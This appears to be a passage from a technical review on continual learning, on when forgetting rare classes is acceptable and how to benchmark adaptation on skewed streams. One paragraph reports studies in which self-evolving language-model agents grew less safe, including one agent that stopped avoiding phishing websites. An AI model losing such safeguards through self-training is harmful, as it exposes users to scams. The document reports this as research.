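where R_t is the reward at step t. The lim inf allows for averages that never settle, by taking the lowest level to which they keep returning. If a classifier earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is its long-run stream accuracy. The learner must maximise r̄ with a limited amount of computation per step. Without that limit, and with unlimited memory, it could retrain on its whole history after every input and would never need to forget. With the limit, old knowledge competes with new knowledge for the same resources.

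Under this objective, old knowledge has value only if it improves later decisions. If lynxes have left the region for good, accuracy on lynxes adds nothing to r̄. Forgetting something the learner will need again is also acceptable, provided it relearns quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project. They add that a learner can benefit from predicting what will return. For example, questions about ice cream come back every summer, while questions about a politician may fade after their term ends.

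Two further arguments concern data and computation. Work on video suggests that the latest inputs are the best guide to the present one, so training on older inputs can do harm. And if computation is scarce, a system should use it on the classes where it prevents the most errors. All of these arguments can hold even if rare classes have value, as long as the drawbacks of keeping a class sometimes outweigh the benefits.

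### Small memories and complete resets

Kumar and colleagues tested the first two claims with handwritten digits. They scrambled the pixels differently for each task and reassigned the digit labels at random, so learning one task helped little with another. One task appeared every second turn, and each of the others appeared once. At each step, the network trained on 16 new labelled pictures and 16 from a replay buffer.

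The first experiment compared a buffer of a million pictures with one of 1,000. Each task had 400 pictures and lasted 2,000 steps, long enough for the network to see each picture 80 times. With the small buffer, the network soon forgot a task that never returned, while with the large one it remembered the task. Average accuracy on the stream was similar in both cases. This follows largely from the design, since forgetting a task that never returns cannot lower stream accuracy. The comparison does show that the larger buffer brought no other substantial benefit, such as faster learning of new tasks. But the tasks were designed to have little in common, and real classes often share features.

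The second comparison erased both the parameters and the buffer after each task. The resets lowered average accuracy when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly when they lasted 20,000. If relearning takes 200 steps, for example, it takes up a tenth of the shorter task but only a hundredth of the longer one.

With long tasks, Kumar and colleagues narrowed the network's hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10. As the network shrank, resetting began to give better results than keeping the old parameters. At 10 units, the accuracy of the network without resets declined over time. They attribute this to too little capacity to remember everything and keep learning, and to a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new data. A reset fixes both problems, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of forgetting old tasks from the benefit of starting with fresh, easily trained parameters.

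These conditions favour relearning because the recurring task filled half the stream and every picture was labelled. A lynx may pass the camera five times in a year, and each visit may end before the network relearns anything.

### Recent frames and long videos

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, studied networks that outline and name the objects in a video, with a second output that reconstructs hidden parts of the picture. As each frame arrives, the method samples from the most recent 16 frames (1.6 seconds), hides 80 per cent of the sampled frames' image patches, and takes one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error. It then predicts the objects in the current frame. The update needs no labels, and its loss contains no class probabilities, so it lacks the direct feedback by which entropy minimisation reinforces a dominant class.

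The table gives results on COCO Videos and the KITTI-STEP test set. COCO Videos consists of three recordings of about five minutes each, made by a person walking around, and KITTI-STEP contains driving videos. Higher scores mean that the predicted objects or regions match the true ones better.

| Method | Frames used for updates | COCO Videos, average precision | KITTI-STEP, mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
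| Frozen model | None | 16.7 | 52.5 |
| TENT | Stream | 16.6 | 52.2 |
| Reset after every frame | Current frame | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| Offline training | Whole video | 33.6 | 51.2 |
| Online training | Latest 16 frames | 37.6 | 54.3 |

Wang and colleagues found that online training with a memory of under two seconds did better than offline training on every frame, including future ones. Offline training did worse even though they chose its stopping point by its test score. They conclude that some forgetting helps. The benefit depends on consecutive frames being alike. When they shuffled the frames of the KITTI-STEP validation videos, online training did worse than the frozen model.

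Their theory explains why an intermediate window works best. For a window of k frames, the expected excess error is at most proportional to

k²β²η² + σ²/k.

Here η limits how much one frame can differ from the next, β measures how strongly such a difference affects the training gradient, and σ² is the noise that comes from training on reconstruction instead of the real task. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated frames. The bound is smallest at k = (σ²/2β²η²)^(1/3); the published formula omits the 2. If σ is 1 and βη is 0.01, the best window is about 17 frames. If the scene changes ten times as fast, the best window is about 4 frames. The derivation assumes that the reconstruction gradient equals the gradient of the real task plus noise that averages to zero, and therefore that there is no systematic bias against any class.

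The results support a short memory more than the permanent loss of an ability. On COCO Videos, the version that reset to its original parameters after every frame achieved 18.7 of the 20.9 points gained by online training. On KITTI-STEP, however, the whole gain depended on carrying the updated parameters forward. Wang and colleagues also treated each video separately, so losses in one did not carry over to the next, and they did not test whether an adapted network could still recognise objects missing from the video.

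Carrying the parameters forward can cause problems on longer recordings. For *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt*, Modi, Noel and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of city walks lasting up to three hours. The online method of Wang and colleagues began to deteriorate after about 50 minutes on these recordings. A sliding window discards old frames, but the updates made on those frames remain in the parameters.

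Modi and colleagues therefore add a correction whenever a frame leaves the window. Before adapting to a frame x, their system stores the features f_old(x). When x leaves the window, the system takes a gradient step to reduce the squared distance

‖f_now(x) − f_old(x)‖²,

which pulls the network's response to that frame back to what it was before. The system also skips the adaptation step when a new frame contains little that is unexpected. It stayed stable over three hours and averaged 49.3 on the city walks, compared with 42.8 for the earlier method. The two systems differ in other ways too, including what they learn to predict, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the correction alone.

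"Forgetting" in that system means undoing a temporary adaptation, which should tend to protect the network's original abilities, including recognition of a rare class. The evidence from long videos supports discarding recent updates once they are out of date, but it gives no reason to let the model lose its ability to recognise the lynx.

### Setting an ability aside and getting it back

Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, accept temporary forgetting as long as the system can recover an old domain quickly. A domain here is a setting such as a room, a camera position or a part of a campus. They freeze a base network with parameters θ₀ and use labelled data to train a separate low-rank addition Δ_k for each domain. In use, the network's parameters are

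θ = θ₀ + Σ c_k Δ_k.

Only the weights c_k change during deployment. Every 16 frames, the system adjusts them by one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error on recent frames, which requires no labels. An addition trained for the garage reconstructs pictures of it better than the others do, so its weight rises when the camera enters the garage. A further step sharpens the weights for the main task, so that the best-matching additions dominate.

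The table shows average accuracy on an action-recognition dataset with eight domains and average overlap score on a walk through five campus settings.

| Method | Actions | Campus |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 64.5% | 0.302 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one domain after another | 60.2% | 0.326 |
| Replay | 66.8% | 0.425 |
| Weights chosen by reconstruction | 69.9% | 0.458 |
| Correct addition always chosen | 71.3% | 0.475 |

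Reconstruction came close to choosing the correct addition every time, but it needed time to do so. The action clips lasted only a few seconds, so Swinnen and Tuytelaars joined 60 clips from the same domain to give the weights time to adjust. On the campus walk, updating every 32 frames or less often was too slow and lowered the score. The method also needs more computing resources as the number of stored additions grows.

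A rare class is harder to recover in this way than a domain. Moving from a garden to a garage changes the whole image, which changes the reconstruction error. But when a lynx walks through a forest that otherwise looks the same as yesterday, the error may change too little for the system to select other parameters.

*Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents in companies. It distinguishes between knowledge that should influence an agent now, knowledge that should lie dormant, and knowledge that the company should retire. An outdated rule can mislead an agent, but if the company suppresses the rule, it can restore it later. Suppression is not enough if the law requires erasure, because the knowledge still exists.

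### Spending limited computation

The frequency replay method of Lesort and colleagues does not replay classes that return less than once in 100 tasks, where each task is a period of training on a few classes. Skipping these classes is reasonable if all errors are equally serious and replay helps every class equally. Suppose a fixed amount of replay raises a class's accuracy by 30 percentage points. This prevents 3 errors per 1,000 inputs for a class that makes up 1 per cent of future inputs, but only 0.3 for a class that makes up 0.1 per cent, so the more common class should get priority for replay.

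The order reverses if an error on the rarer class does 20 times as much harm, because preventing 0.3 of those errors is then worth as much as preventing 6 ordinary ones. Replay may also help a rare class more, since the model already gets practice on common classes from the stream. Lesort and colleagues suggest that prioritizing infrequent classes could improve results on streams like theirs. A frequency cut-off therefore saves computation but is little help in deciding which classes to replay. The buffer used by Lesort and colleagues still stores pictures of the skipped classes, so a system could resume replaying them if they became more important.

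### A rule for weighing the loss

These arguments become easier to test once they include the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the future share of the rare class. Let G be the gain in accuracy on common classes from adaptation, and L the loss in accuracy on the rare class. An error on a common input costs C_common, and an error on a rare input costs C_rare. Adaptation pays if

(1 − p) · G · C_common > p · L · C_rare.

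Dividing through gives the highest cost ratio at which adaptation still pays:

C_rare / C_common < (1 − p)G / (pL).

Suppose that lynxes make up 0.1 per cent of the pictures, and that adaptation raises accuracy on common species from 90 to 92 per cent but lowers accuracy on lynxes from 80 to 20 per cent. On average, in 1,000 pictures, adaptation prevents about 20 errors on the 999 pictures of common species (999 × 0.02) and adds 0.6 errors on the one picture of a lynx. Adaptation is therefore worthwhile if missing a lynx is less than about 33 times (19.98 / 0.6) as bad as an error on a common species.

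In this example, adapting raises stream accuracy from 90.0 to 91.9 per cent but lowers class-balanced accuracy from 85 to 56 per cent if we treat the common species as one class. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to adapt, because each metric has a built-in cost ratio. The ratio is 1 for stream accuracy and 999 for class-balanced accuracy with two classes, which gives the one lynx as much weight as all the other pictures together. A group should adapt if it puts the ratio at 10, but not if it puts it at 100.

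The threshold depends strongly on the share of lynxes. With the same accuracies, it is 3.3 if lynxes make up 1 per cent of the pictures and 333 if they make up 0.01 per cent. It also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a more restrained update raises accuracy on common classes to 91.5 per cent and lowers lynx accuracy only to 75 per cent. Compared with this update, full adaptation makes 5 fewer errors on common classes and 0.55 more on lynxes per 1,000 pictures. Full adaptation is the better choice only if a lynx error is less than about 9 times as bad as an error on a common class.

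Such alternatives may well exist. Correcting the outputs for a new class prior leaves the network's ability to recognise lynxes intact, and cautious updates in the SCALAR tests improved accuracy on the classes present with little sign of general forgetting. A group should check whether it can get the 2-point gain another way before accepting a 60-point loss.

Fast relearning raises the threshold. Suppose lynxes come in visits of 50 pictures and the network returns to 80 per cent after the first 10. The extra errors are then confined to a fifth of the lynx pictures and amount to 0.12 per 1,000 pictures overall, so the threshold rises to about 167. If each visit has only five pictures, it ends before the network can recover, and the threshold stays at 33.

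### Rare errors can be the expensive ones

The most obvious objection to forgetting a rare class is that frequency does not measure importance. An error on a boar slightly distorts a count, but missing a lynx may lose the only record of the species that year. Defenders of forgetting can accept this, because Kumar and colleagues' framework allows the reward to be any function of the history, the action and the outcome, so a group can penalize a missed lynx as heavily as it likes. Their digit experiments use plain accuracy, however, which weights all errors equally, so the results don't cover cases where rare errors matter more.

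Another problem is that raising the cost of a miss cannot protect a class that will return only a finite number of times. If lynxes will return exactly ten more times, missing all ten leaves r̄ unchanged at any finite cost, because the losses are averaged over infinitely many steps. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example of an agent that performs badly for its first 10,000 steps and still earns the same average. They mention extra criteria that are sensitive to performance over a finite time, but suspect that many continual-learning problems will not need them. For rare and costly events, a finite planning period is safer, and the cost rule above works with one.

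Language models that keep learning from their own activity may lose the habit of refraining from action, which ordinary tasks seldom require. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that store experience from past tasks and reuse it. Agents whose experience came only from harmless tasks became less safe in high-stakes situations, even though the model's weights had not changed. The stored experience shows how to carry out tasks and contains little about when to decline. Adding more examples made safety worse, even when each was harmless by itself.

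Updating the weights can have a similar effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated. One computer-using agent stopped avoiding phishing websites after self-training. Neither study varied how often the agents needed to refrain, so they do not show that rarity caused the decline. But success on everyday tasks hid the loss of a behaviour that matters in a few dangerous ones.

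### A class that has not appeared may still return

Forgetting a rare class is safest when something prevents the class from returning. Kumar and colleagues give the example of fraud techniques that new security measures have made impossible. But if criminals have only stopped using a technique, they may return to it because the detector has forgotten it, a risk described in the work on money laundering and malware.

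When a class is absent from a sample, the sample gives only an upper limit on the class's share. After 900 independent pictures without a lynx, that limit is about 0.33 per cent, and using it in the example lowers the threshold from 33 to about 10. After 100,000 such pictures, the limit falls to about 0.003 per cent and the threshold rises above 1,000. Both calculations assume that the share stays the same, so they do not cover a change of season or an opponent who adapts.

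Defenders of forgetting can reply that a system should predict when a class will return instead of preserving every class. This works for lynxes that pass every March, but it requires a record long enough to reveal the pattern. Kumar and colleagues also use a coin game to argue for continued checking. Each head earns one point. Coin A lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and at each step there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a new coin replaces it.

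After coin B has landed tails, the expected reward from tossing it again at once is only 0.0005, but the best strategy is still to try it again eventually. Testing it loses at most 0.8 points in expectation, while a coin that always lands heads would earn an extra 0.2 points per toss for about 1,000 tosses. If a new coin replaced B at almost every step, testing it would be pointless because the result would be out of date immediately. Similarly, a group that drops the lynx class should still have someone label an occasional sample of pictures if a returning lynx is likely to stay for a while.

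### Relearning begins with noticing the loss

The engineer who has forgotten a programming language knows they have forgotten it and can set aside time to study, but a network that confidently labels a lynx as a boar gives no sign that it has forgotten the lynx. In the digit experiments, every training picture came with its correct label, so the network was corrected whenever it made a mistake. If labels arrive four weeks late, a lynx that visits for three weeks is gone before relearning starts.

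The labelling procedure can make this worse. If volunteers check only the pictures that the network labels as lynx, they will have nothing to check once it stops predicting lynx. The network can then relearn the class only if somebody finds a missed lynx by chance, or if volunteers also label a sample of pictures chosen regardless of its predictions.

Swinnen and Tuytelaars showed that recovery without labels is possible, but their system had stored what it needed beforehand. A method that keeps rewriting a single set of parameters has no such store. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) tests whether errors build up when earlier environments keep coming back. Its proposed method monitors the model for signs of approaching collapse and adjusts adaptation accordingly, which made it more stable than existing methods. Without such adjustments,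 a return to familiar conditions does not guarantee recovery. In Amar and Lindenbaum's tests, EATA's error rose over repeated passes with fast updates.

The best reply to this objection is to keep a copy of the frozen model. The copy takes up little storage, and a group that finds a missed lynx can go back to it the same day. Running both models on every picture would also show where they disagree, but would roughly double the computation needed for prediction. A saved copy cannot undo mistakes already made, and it does not help if the group never learns that the lynx is back.

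### Conditions for accepting the loss

If a class cannot return, forgetting it is harmless unless its features help with other classes. If it can return, accepting the loss is reasonable under these conditions:

1. The cost rule favours adaptation even at the highest plausible share of the class and the highest plausible cost of an error.
2. No affordable method, such as output correction, a balanced buffer or smaller updates, achieves most of the gain while keeping the class.
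3. Somebody checks for the class in a way that doesn't depend on the adapted model's predictions.
4. The group can restore the class from a saved model or stored examples, or relearn it while most of the visit is still to come. If neither is possible, the cost rule must cover every error until the class disappears again.

Applying the rule also requires estimating how much accuracy on the class has fallen, which can't be done from a stream that doesn't contain the class. The conservation group's deer and boar camera would probably fail the third condition first, because a volunteer who collects the card once a month and checks only the predicted lynxes would never see any lynxes the network missed.

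## How to build and score a test suite with skewed labels

The choice of score can decide which model looks better. Suppose a stream has 50 head classes with 100 pictures each and 950 tail classes with one picture each, the mix that Amar and Lindenbaum used. An adapted model recognises 60 per cent of the head pictures and none of the tail pictures, while a frozen model recognises 45 per cent of both. The adapted model scores higher on accuracy over all pictures, at about 50 per cent against 45, but far lower on accuracy averaged over classes, at 3 per cent against 45.

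| Model | Head classes | Tail classes | Stream accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 60% | 0% | 50.4% | 3.0% |
| Frozen | 45% | 45% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The head classes account for 84 per cent of the pictures but 5 per cent of the classes. The adapted model therefore scores 5 points higher on stream accuracy but 42 points lower on class-balanced accuracy.

Some pooled scores barely show the difference between the adapted and frozen models. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes an average that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and pools all the answers. With m classes and an ordinary accuracy of a, the pooled accuracy is 1 − 2(1 − a)/m. With 1,000 classes, the adapted model scores 99.90 per cent and the frozen one 99.89, because almost every answer is an easy "no".

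Real records show the same problem. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptation methods on six tabular datasets, including medical and voting records, using class-balanced accuracy and macro-F1. TENT did not beat the frozen network in class-balanced accuracy on any of them. On the data about lead exposure in children, the frozen network and six existing adaptation methods all had a class-balanced accuracy of 50.0 per cent, which a two-class model gets by always giving the same answer. If that answer is the common class, with share q, the macro-F1 is q/(1 + q), so the published value of 47.9 per cent implies that q is about 92 per cent. A model that never detects the rare outcome would therefore have a stream accuracy of about 92 per cent.

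### Making a skewed stream

The standard sets of corrupted photographs have equal numbers of pictures in each class. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists 950,000 pictures each for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C and 4.75 million for ImageNet-C, covering 19 corruptions at five levels. For one corruption at one level, CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 pictures per class, CIFAR-100-C has 100 and ImageNet-C has 50. Experimenters have to add the skew themselves, and each way of adding it tests something different.

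| Recipe | Skew it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet class shares for each stretch | Runs | Rarity, if class totals stay equal |
| Long-tailed subsampling, shuffled | Rarity | Runs and planned absences |
| Fixed head classes | Lasting rarity | Changes in which classes are common |
| Rotating head classes | Rarity that moves between classes | Lasting rarity of the same classes |
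| Class subset | Absence | Return, unless the classes come back later |
| Return probabilities | Gaps between visits | Unequal shares within a step, unless added |

Alhuwaider and colleagues list four standard settings, two of which use *Dirichlet sampling*. In one of these, the pictures' appearance shifts once and then stays the same. In the second, called practical test-time adaptation, their appearance keeps changing. The other two settings use well-mixed batches, so they do not test skew.

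The concentration parameter γ means different things on different datasets. If K classes share the same γ, two pictures from the same stretch show the same class with an average probability of

(γ + 1) / (Kγ + 1).

With γ = 0.1, this is 55 per cent for ten classes but only 10 per cent for a hundred. A measured property of the stream, such as the average run length, is therefore worth reporting along with γ.

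*Long-tailed subsampling* usually makes the class sizes shrink by a constant factor. If ρ is the imbalance ratio, the kth largest class has

n_k = n_1 · ρ^(−(k−1)/(K−1))

pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, a ratio of 100 gives class sizes of 1,000, 599, 359 and so on down to 10. On CIFAR-100-C, it leaves a single picture in the rarest class, and ImageNet-C can't reach it without repeating pictures. It also matters which classes become rare, because some are harder to recognise than others. If cats are always in the tail, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from rarity or from cats being difficult. Using several streams with different classes in the tail avoids this problem.

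For their *head and tail streams*, Amar and Lindenbaum reach a ratio of 100 on ImageNet-C by drawing the head pictures with replacement, and in another version they vary the ratio between 25 and 250. They choose the pictures in advance and give every method the same stream, so no method gets an easier draw. If the head classes change at random with each of 15 corruptions, about 54 per cent of all classes will be in the head at least once, so a test of lasting rarity has to keep the same head classes throughout.

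For *class subsets*, Weerasinghe and colleagues define the class inclusion ratio as the share of classes that appear in the stream. At a ratio of 0.1, ImageNet-C has at most 5,000 different pictures for each corruption, so their streams of 150,000 pictures show each one at least 30 times on average. The test pictures must therefore come from outside the stream.

Hemati and colleagues built two generators for streams in which classes return. The first divides each class's images into slots and randomly assigns the same number of slots to every step, so each image appears exactly once. Classes repeat more often when each step has more slots. The second randomly draws the step at which each class first appears, and the class then returns at each later step with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, the average wait is ten steps, and about 4 per cent of waits last more than 30 steps.

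A Markov chain, in which the next class depends on the current one, lets a tester set the length of runs and the rarity of a class separately. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) mentions a benchmark, UniTTA, that uses such a chain to model 36 kinds of stream. In a simple version, each picture repeats the previous class with probability s. Otherwise, the generator draws a new class, with a 1 per cent chance of a badger. Badgers make up 1 per cent of the stream for any s below 1, but their spacing depends on s. When s is 0, the average gap between badgers is about 100 pictures. When s is 0.9, badgers come in runs of about ten pictures, and the average gap between runs is 1,000 pictures. A report that gives only the 1 per cent share omits this difference.

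Researchers can also control the changes while recording real data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) presents 11 datasets from an optical sensor that measures insect flight. The type and timing of each change are known, which is rarely true of camera-trap data.

### Scoring predictions as they arrive

With labelled streams, the usual procedure is *prequential evaluation*, or test-then-train. The model predicts each input's class, and the evaluator scores the prediction before the model learns from the label. This measures how well the model handles current inputs. Continual-learning studies usually test the model on held-out examples of everything it has learned so far. Cossu and colleagues recommend using both, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

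When class shares change, overall accuracy on the stream can change even if recall (the accuracy on each class) stays the same. Prati and de Faria therefore look for drops in recall and in the corresponding rate for the other classes. Their detector keeps a separate memory for each class and, unlike detectors based on the overall error rate, raised no excess false alarms when only the class shares changed.

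Recall over a recent window is undefined for a class that does not appear in it. If a class makes up 0.1 per cent of the stream, a window of 1,000 independent inputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. Some software then records the recall as 0 or 1. Suppose nine classes each have a recall of 80 per cent and a tenth is missing. The class-balanced accuracy is 72 per cent if the software records 0 for the missing class, 82 per cent if it records 1, and 80 per cent if it averages only the nine classes present. Prati and de Faria report no value for a class that has no checked examples.

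Late labels are harder to handle. Until a label arrives, Prati and de Faria count the input using the model's own calibrated class probabilities. On real data, this recovered recall in some settings but corrected precision only partly. The error in the estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. An adapting network that has become overconfident would therefore seem to perform better than it does, so this method is a poor way to detect collapse.

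Streams with long runs also need a comparison with a predictor that simply repeats the last true label. On a widely used set of electricity-market data, Souza and colleagues report that this predictor scores 85.33 per cent, whereas a simple statistical classifier with drift detection scores 81.23. The *Kappa-Temporal* measure expresses the comparison as

κ = (a − a_repeat) / (1 − a_repeat),

where a is the classifier's accuracy and a_repeat is the accuracy of repeating the last label. Here κ is −0.28, and any value below zero means that the classifier did worse than repetition.

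This measure becomes unstable when runs are long. If runs average 20 pictures, repetition scores 95 per cent, and one extra point of accuracy raises κ from 0 to 0.2. Class-balanced accuracy does not solve the problem, because repetition also scores 95 per cent on a rare class that comes in runs of 20. Repetition is always wrong on the first picture of a run, so accuracy on these first pictures better indicates whether the model recognises a class when it returns. A system without labels cannot use the repeating predictor, but an evaluator with labels can still compute its score.

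### Testing every class on held-out pictures

The stream contains few examples of its rarest classes and none of absent ones. A separate test set with the same number of pictures from every class can measure accuracy on both. Weerasinghe and colleagues compute their main score, *all-class accuracy*, on such a set, but it combines present and absent classes. The two groups need separate scores because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. If a model gains 30 points on 100 present classes and loses 3 points on 900 absent ones, its all-class accuracy still rises by 0.3 points.

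Hemati and colleagues compared replay buffers by *missing-class accuracy*, which does not measure accuracy on the classes that are present. In their ER-ACE test with ten infrequent classes out of 100, missing-class accuracy reached 75.3 per cent with the frequency-aware buffer, while the frequent classes must have averaged only about 59 per cent.

The SCALAR tests measure forgetting by *post-stream clean error*, which must be compared with the clean error before the stream. In one configuration that Amar and Lindenbaum tested on CIFAR-100-C, clean error went from about 17.3 per cent at the start to 16.7 per cent at the end, so there was no sign of forgetting on average. This measure misses damage that the model recovers from before the stream ends and damage that appears only in fog or noise.

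*Worst-class accuracy* is the lowest of the per-class accuracies, so it reveals a lost class even when the average is good. With small samples, it is biased downwards. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80 per cent on each of 100 classes, and the test has ten pictures per class. There is a 96 per cent chance that at least one class scores 50 per cent or lower. To avoid this bias, an evaluator can use half of the pictures to find the worst class and the other half to measure its accuracy.

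A balanced test batch can also hide damage if the network recomputes its batch statistics, because the batch gives statistics close to those from training. In deployment, a batch may contain one lynx and 63 deer. The evaluator should therefore also test each rare picture in a batch with current pictures from the stream, using a copy of the model so that the original doesn't adapt to the test pictures.

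### Drops in accuracy between tests

Two models can have the same average accuracy over a run even if one is improving and the other is failing. Weerasinghe and colleagues measure instability by the *peak-to-average reduction*,

(peak accuracy / average accuracy − 1) × 100%.

This formula detects a model that reaches a high accuracy and then loses it, but its value does not depend on the order of the results. A model whose accuracy falls steadily from 60 to 20 per cent has a peak of 60, an average of 40 and a reduction of 50 per cent. A model whose accuracy rises steadily from 20 to 60 per cent gets the same value. Reporting the final accuracy as well distinguishes the two.

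The timing of the tests matters too. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested networks on labelled streams after every update instead of only at the end of each task. Its *average minimum accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network finished learning it, averaged over those tasks.

In one experiment, a network with a replay buffer learned 100 classes of photographs, five at a time. At the end, its average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9 per cent. Its average minimum accuracy was 0.5 per cent, so it had almost completely lost most earlier tasks at some point before partly recovering. When the researchers tested only once every 1,000 updates, the average minimum was 3.6 per cent, because they missed the deepest drops. De Lange and colleagues call this temporary loss the *stability gap*. If the model misclassifies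 a lynx during such a drop, its later recovery does not correct that mistake.

De Lange and colleagues also define *windowed forgetting*, the largest fall in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests. It suits deployment streams because it doesn't require separate tasks. In the same experiment, the largest fall in a task's accuracy within ten tests averaged 56.6 points. Testing after every update takes a lot of computation, which De Lange and colleagues limited by using 1,000 pictures for each task. Testing often just after the class mix changes, and less often at other times, also saves computation.

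### How many examples a rare class needs

If a model recognises 8 of 10 lynxes, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy on lynxes runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. The model could therefore miss half of all lynxes or find nearly all of them. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side requires around 250 lynxes.

Collecting these examples from the stream can take a very long time. If 0.1 per cent of the pictures show lynxes, 10,000 pictures will include ten lynx pictures on average, but there is a 46 per cent chance of getting fewer. It takes about 15,700 pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of at least ten lynx pictures, and 250,000 to get 250 on average. If the camera takes ten pictures of each passing animal, ten lynx pictures may all show the same visit. The evaluator should then count visits instead of pictures, since a model tends to get pictures from the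 same visit all right or all wrong.

Estimating average accuracy over many rare classes takes far fewer examples per class than estimating accuracy for each class separately. In the first example, the frozen model is tested on one picture from each of 950 tail classes, which shows almost nothing about any single class. Yet the standard error of its class-balanced accuracy is only about 1.5 percentage points, because the sampling noise in individual classes largely averages out. A test like this can detect a drop in accuracy across much of the tail, but not the loss of one important class.

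A separate test set solves the shortage if labelled pictures exist elsewhere. The conservation group could use lynx pictures from its archive or other cameras, as long as none were in the training data. Pictures from a zoo or a different forest may be easier or harder than those from the group's own camera. The frozen model's score on the same pictures shows how difficult they are, and the difference between its score and the adapting model's is more informative than either score alone.

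Testing both models on the same pictures also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the frozen model recognises 80 of 100 lynxes and the adapted model recognises 70. If each model were tested on a different set of 100 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 12 percentage points either side. If both were tested on the same 100 pictures, and only the frozen model was right on 12 and only the adapted model on 2, the interval would extend about 7 points either side. It is narrower because the models are both right or both wrong on the other 86 pictures.

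A suite that leaves out classes with too few pictures, as StreamTrap's main test does, should name them.

### Tuning without labels from the target

A benchmark has labels, so its designers can easily tune a method in ways that a user without labels couldn't. Wang and colleagues say inconsistent tuning is one reason published studies of test-time adaptation reach conflicting conclusions.

Tuning practices vary widely. Weerasinghe and colleagues used the learning rates and batch sizes from each method's original implementation. Amar and Lindenbaum chose a learning rate at which EATA stayed stable across runs, and their definition of collapse depends on labelled clean images. De Lange and colleagues searched a grid of settings and deliberately kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out evaluation data, to show that even a well-tuned method suffers large temporary drops. Using the same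 procedure to predict how a method will perform in use would overestimate its performance.

A fairer approach is to tune on development streams made from labelled images the group already has, then fix the settings before the test. The development streams should use different corruptions and rare classes from the test streams. The corrupted image sets contain 19 corruptions, and most studies use 15, which leaves four for tuning. The separation is imperfect because some of those four resemble corruptions in the test.

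The group also doesn't know how skewed the real stream will be. It can tune on several kinds of skew, including long absences of a class, and choose the setting whose worst result is best. That may lower accuracy on an easy stream, but it makes the group less likely to choose a setting that works only when classes are well mixed. Publishing results over a range of learning rates lets readers see how much the results depend on the learning rate.

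Speed is another condition that benchmarks often ignore. In one of the tests by Sreeram and colleagues, new batches keep arriving while the model is busy, and it loses those it cannot process in time. The score is

share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches.

If a frozen model keeps up with the stream and scores 45 per cent, an adapting model that processes only half the batches needs 90 per cent accuracy on them to match it. Sreeram and colleagues ran 240 tests under various time limits, and the method that won most often without a limit lost in 211 of them. Slow methods are particularly risky for rare classes, because the model may skip the batch in which a lynx passes the camera.

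### Repeated runs

Adaptation can help on average even if it often does harm, so a user who adapts to a single batch needs to know how often it does harm as well as its average effect. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests this with small, skewed batches of images from five classes. Each condition has 900 trials, which combine 15 networks, three random seeds and 20 draws. In one condition with batches of 16, the networks predicted only three of the five classes on average. The paper's adaptation method raised the F1 score by 0.024 on average but lowered it in 46.5 per cent of the trials. In another condition, with batches of 64 and a different class mix, it raised the score by 0.081 on average and lowered it in 12.8 per cent of the trials.

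Averages are even less informative when only some runs collapse. In the SCALAR tests where EATA collapsed in four of eight runs, its average clean error was 67 per cent. Collapse was defined as an error above 95 per cent, so the other four runs must have averaged between 34 and 39 per cent. The overall average represents neither group. Reporting the number of collapsed runs and the result of every run is more informative.

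A few successful runs do not show that collapse is unlikely. If a method collapses in none of three runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its collapse rate is still 63 per cent. With no collapses in eight runs, the limit is 31 per cent, and it takes 59 runs without a collapse to bring it below 5 per cent. The runs should vary the order of the stream and the choice of rare classes as well as the random seed, since each could trigger a collapse.

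### A protocol

The following steps combine these checks for a group that wants to know whether to let a model adapt.

1. **Set the error costs and fix the settings.** Before seeing any results, the group states how much worse an error on each rare class is than an error on a common one, and gives a plausible range for each class's future share. It tunes the method on development streams and doesn't change the settings afterwards.

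2. **Score the stream.** The group runs the method on streams with runs, rarity and absence, first separately and then together. It reports stream accuracy, class-balanced accuracy and accuracy on the first picture of each run. It gives every method the same pictures in the same order, and states how often each picture repeats.

3. **Score every class on held-out pictures.** During and after the stream, the group tests a copy of the model on new pictures of all classes, both clean and under current conditions. It reports present, rare and absent classes separately, with the number of examples and a confidence interval for each important class. It also records the lowest and the final accuracy.

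4. **Bring absent classes back.** The group removes some classes for periods of different lengths, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pictures, and then returns each for a visit of 50. Adaptation continues during the visit, because it may either repair the loss or make it worse. The group scores the first picture, the first ten and the whole visit. A control stream in which the same classes never leave separates the effect of their absence from the effect of long adaptation.

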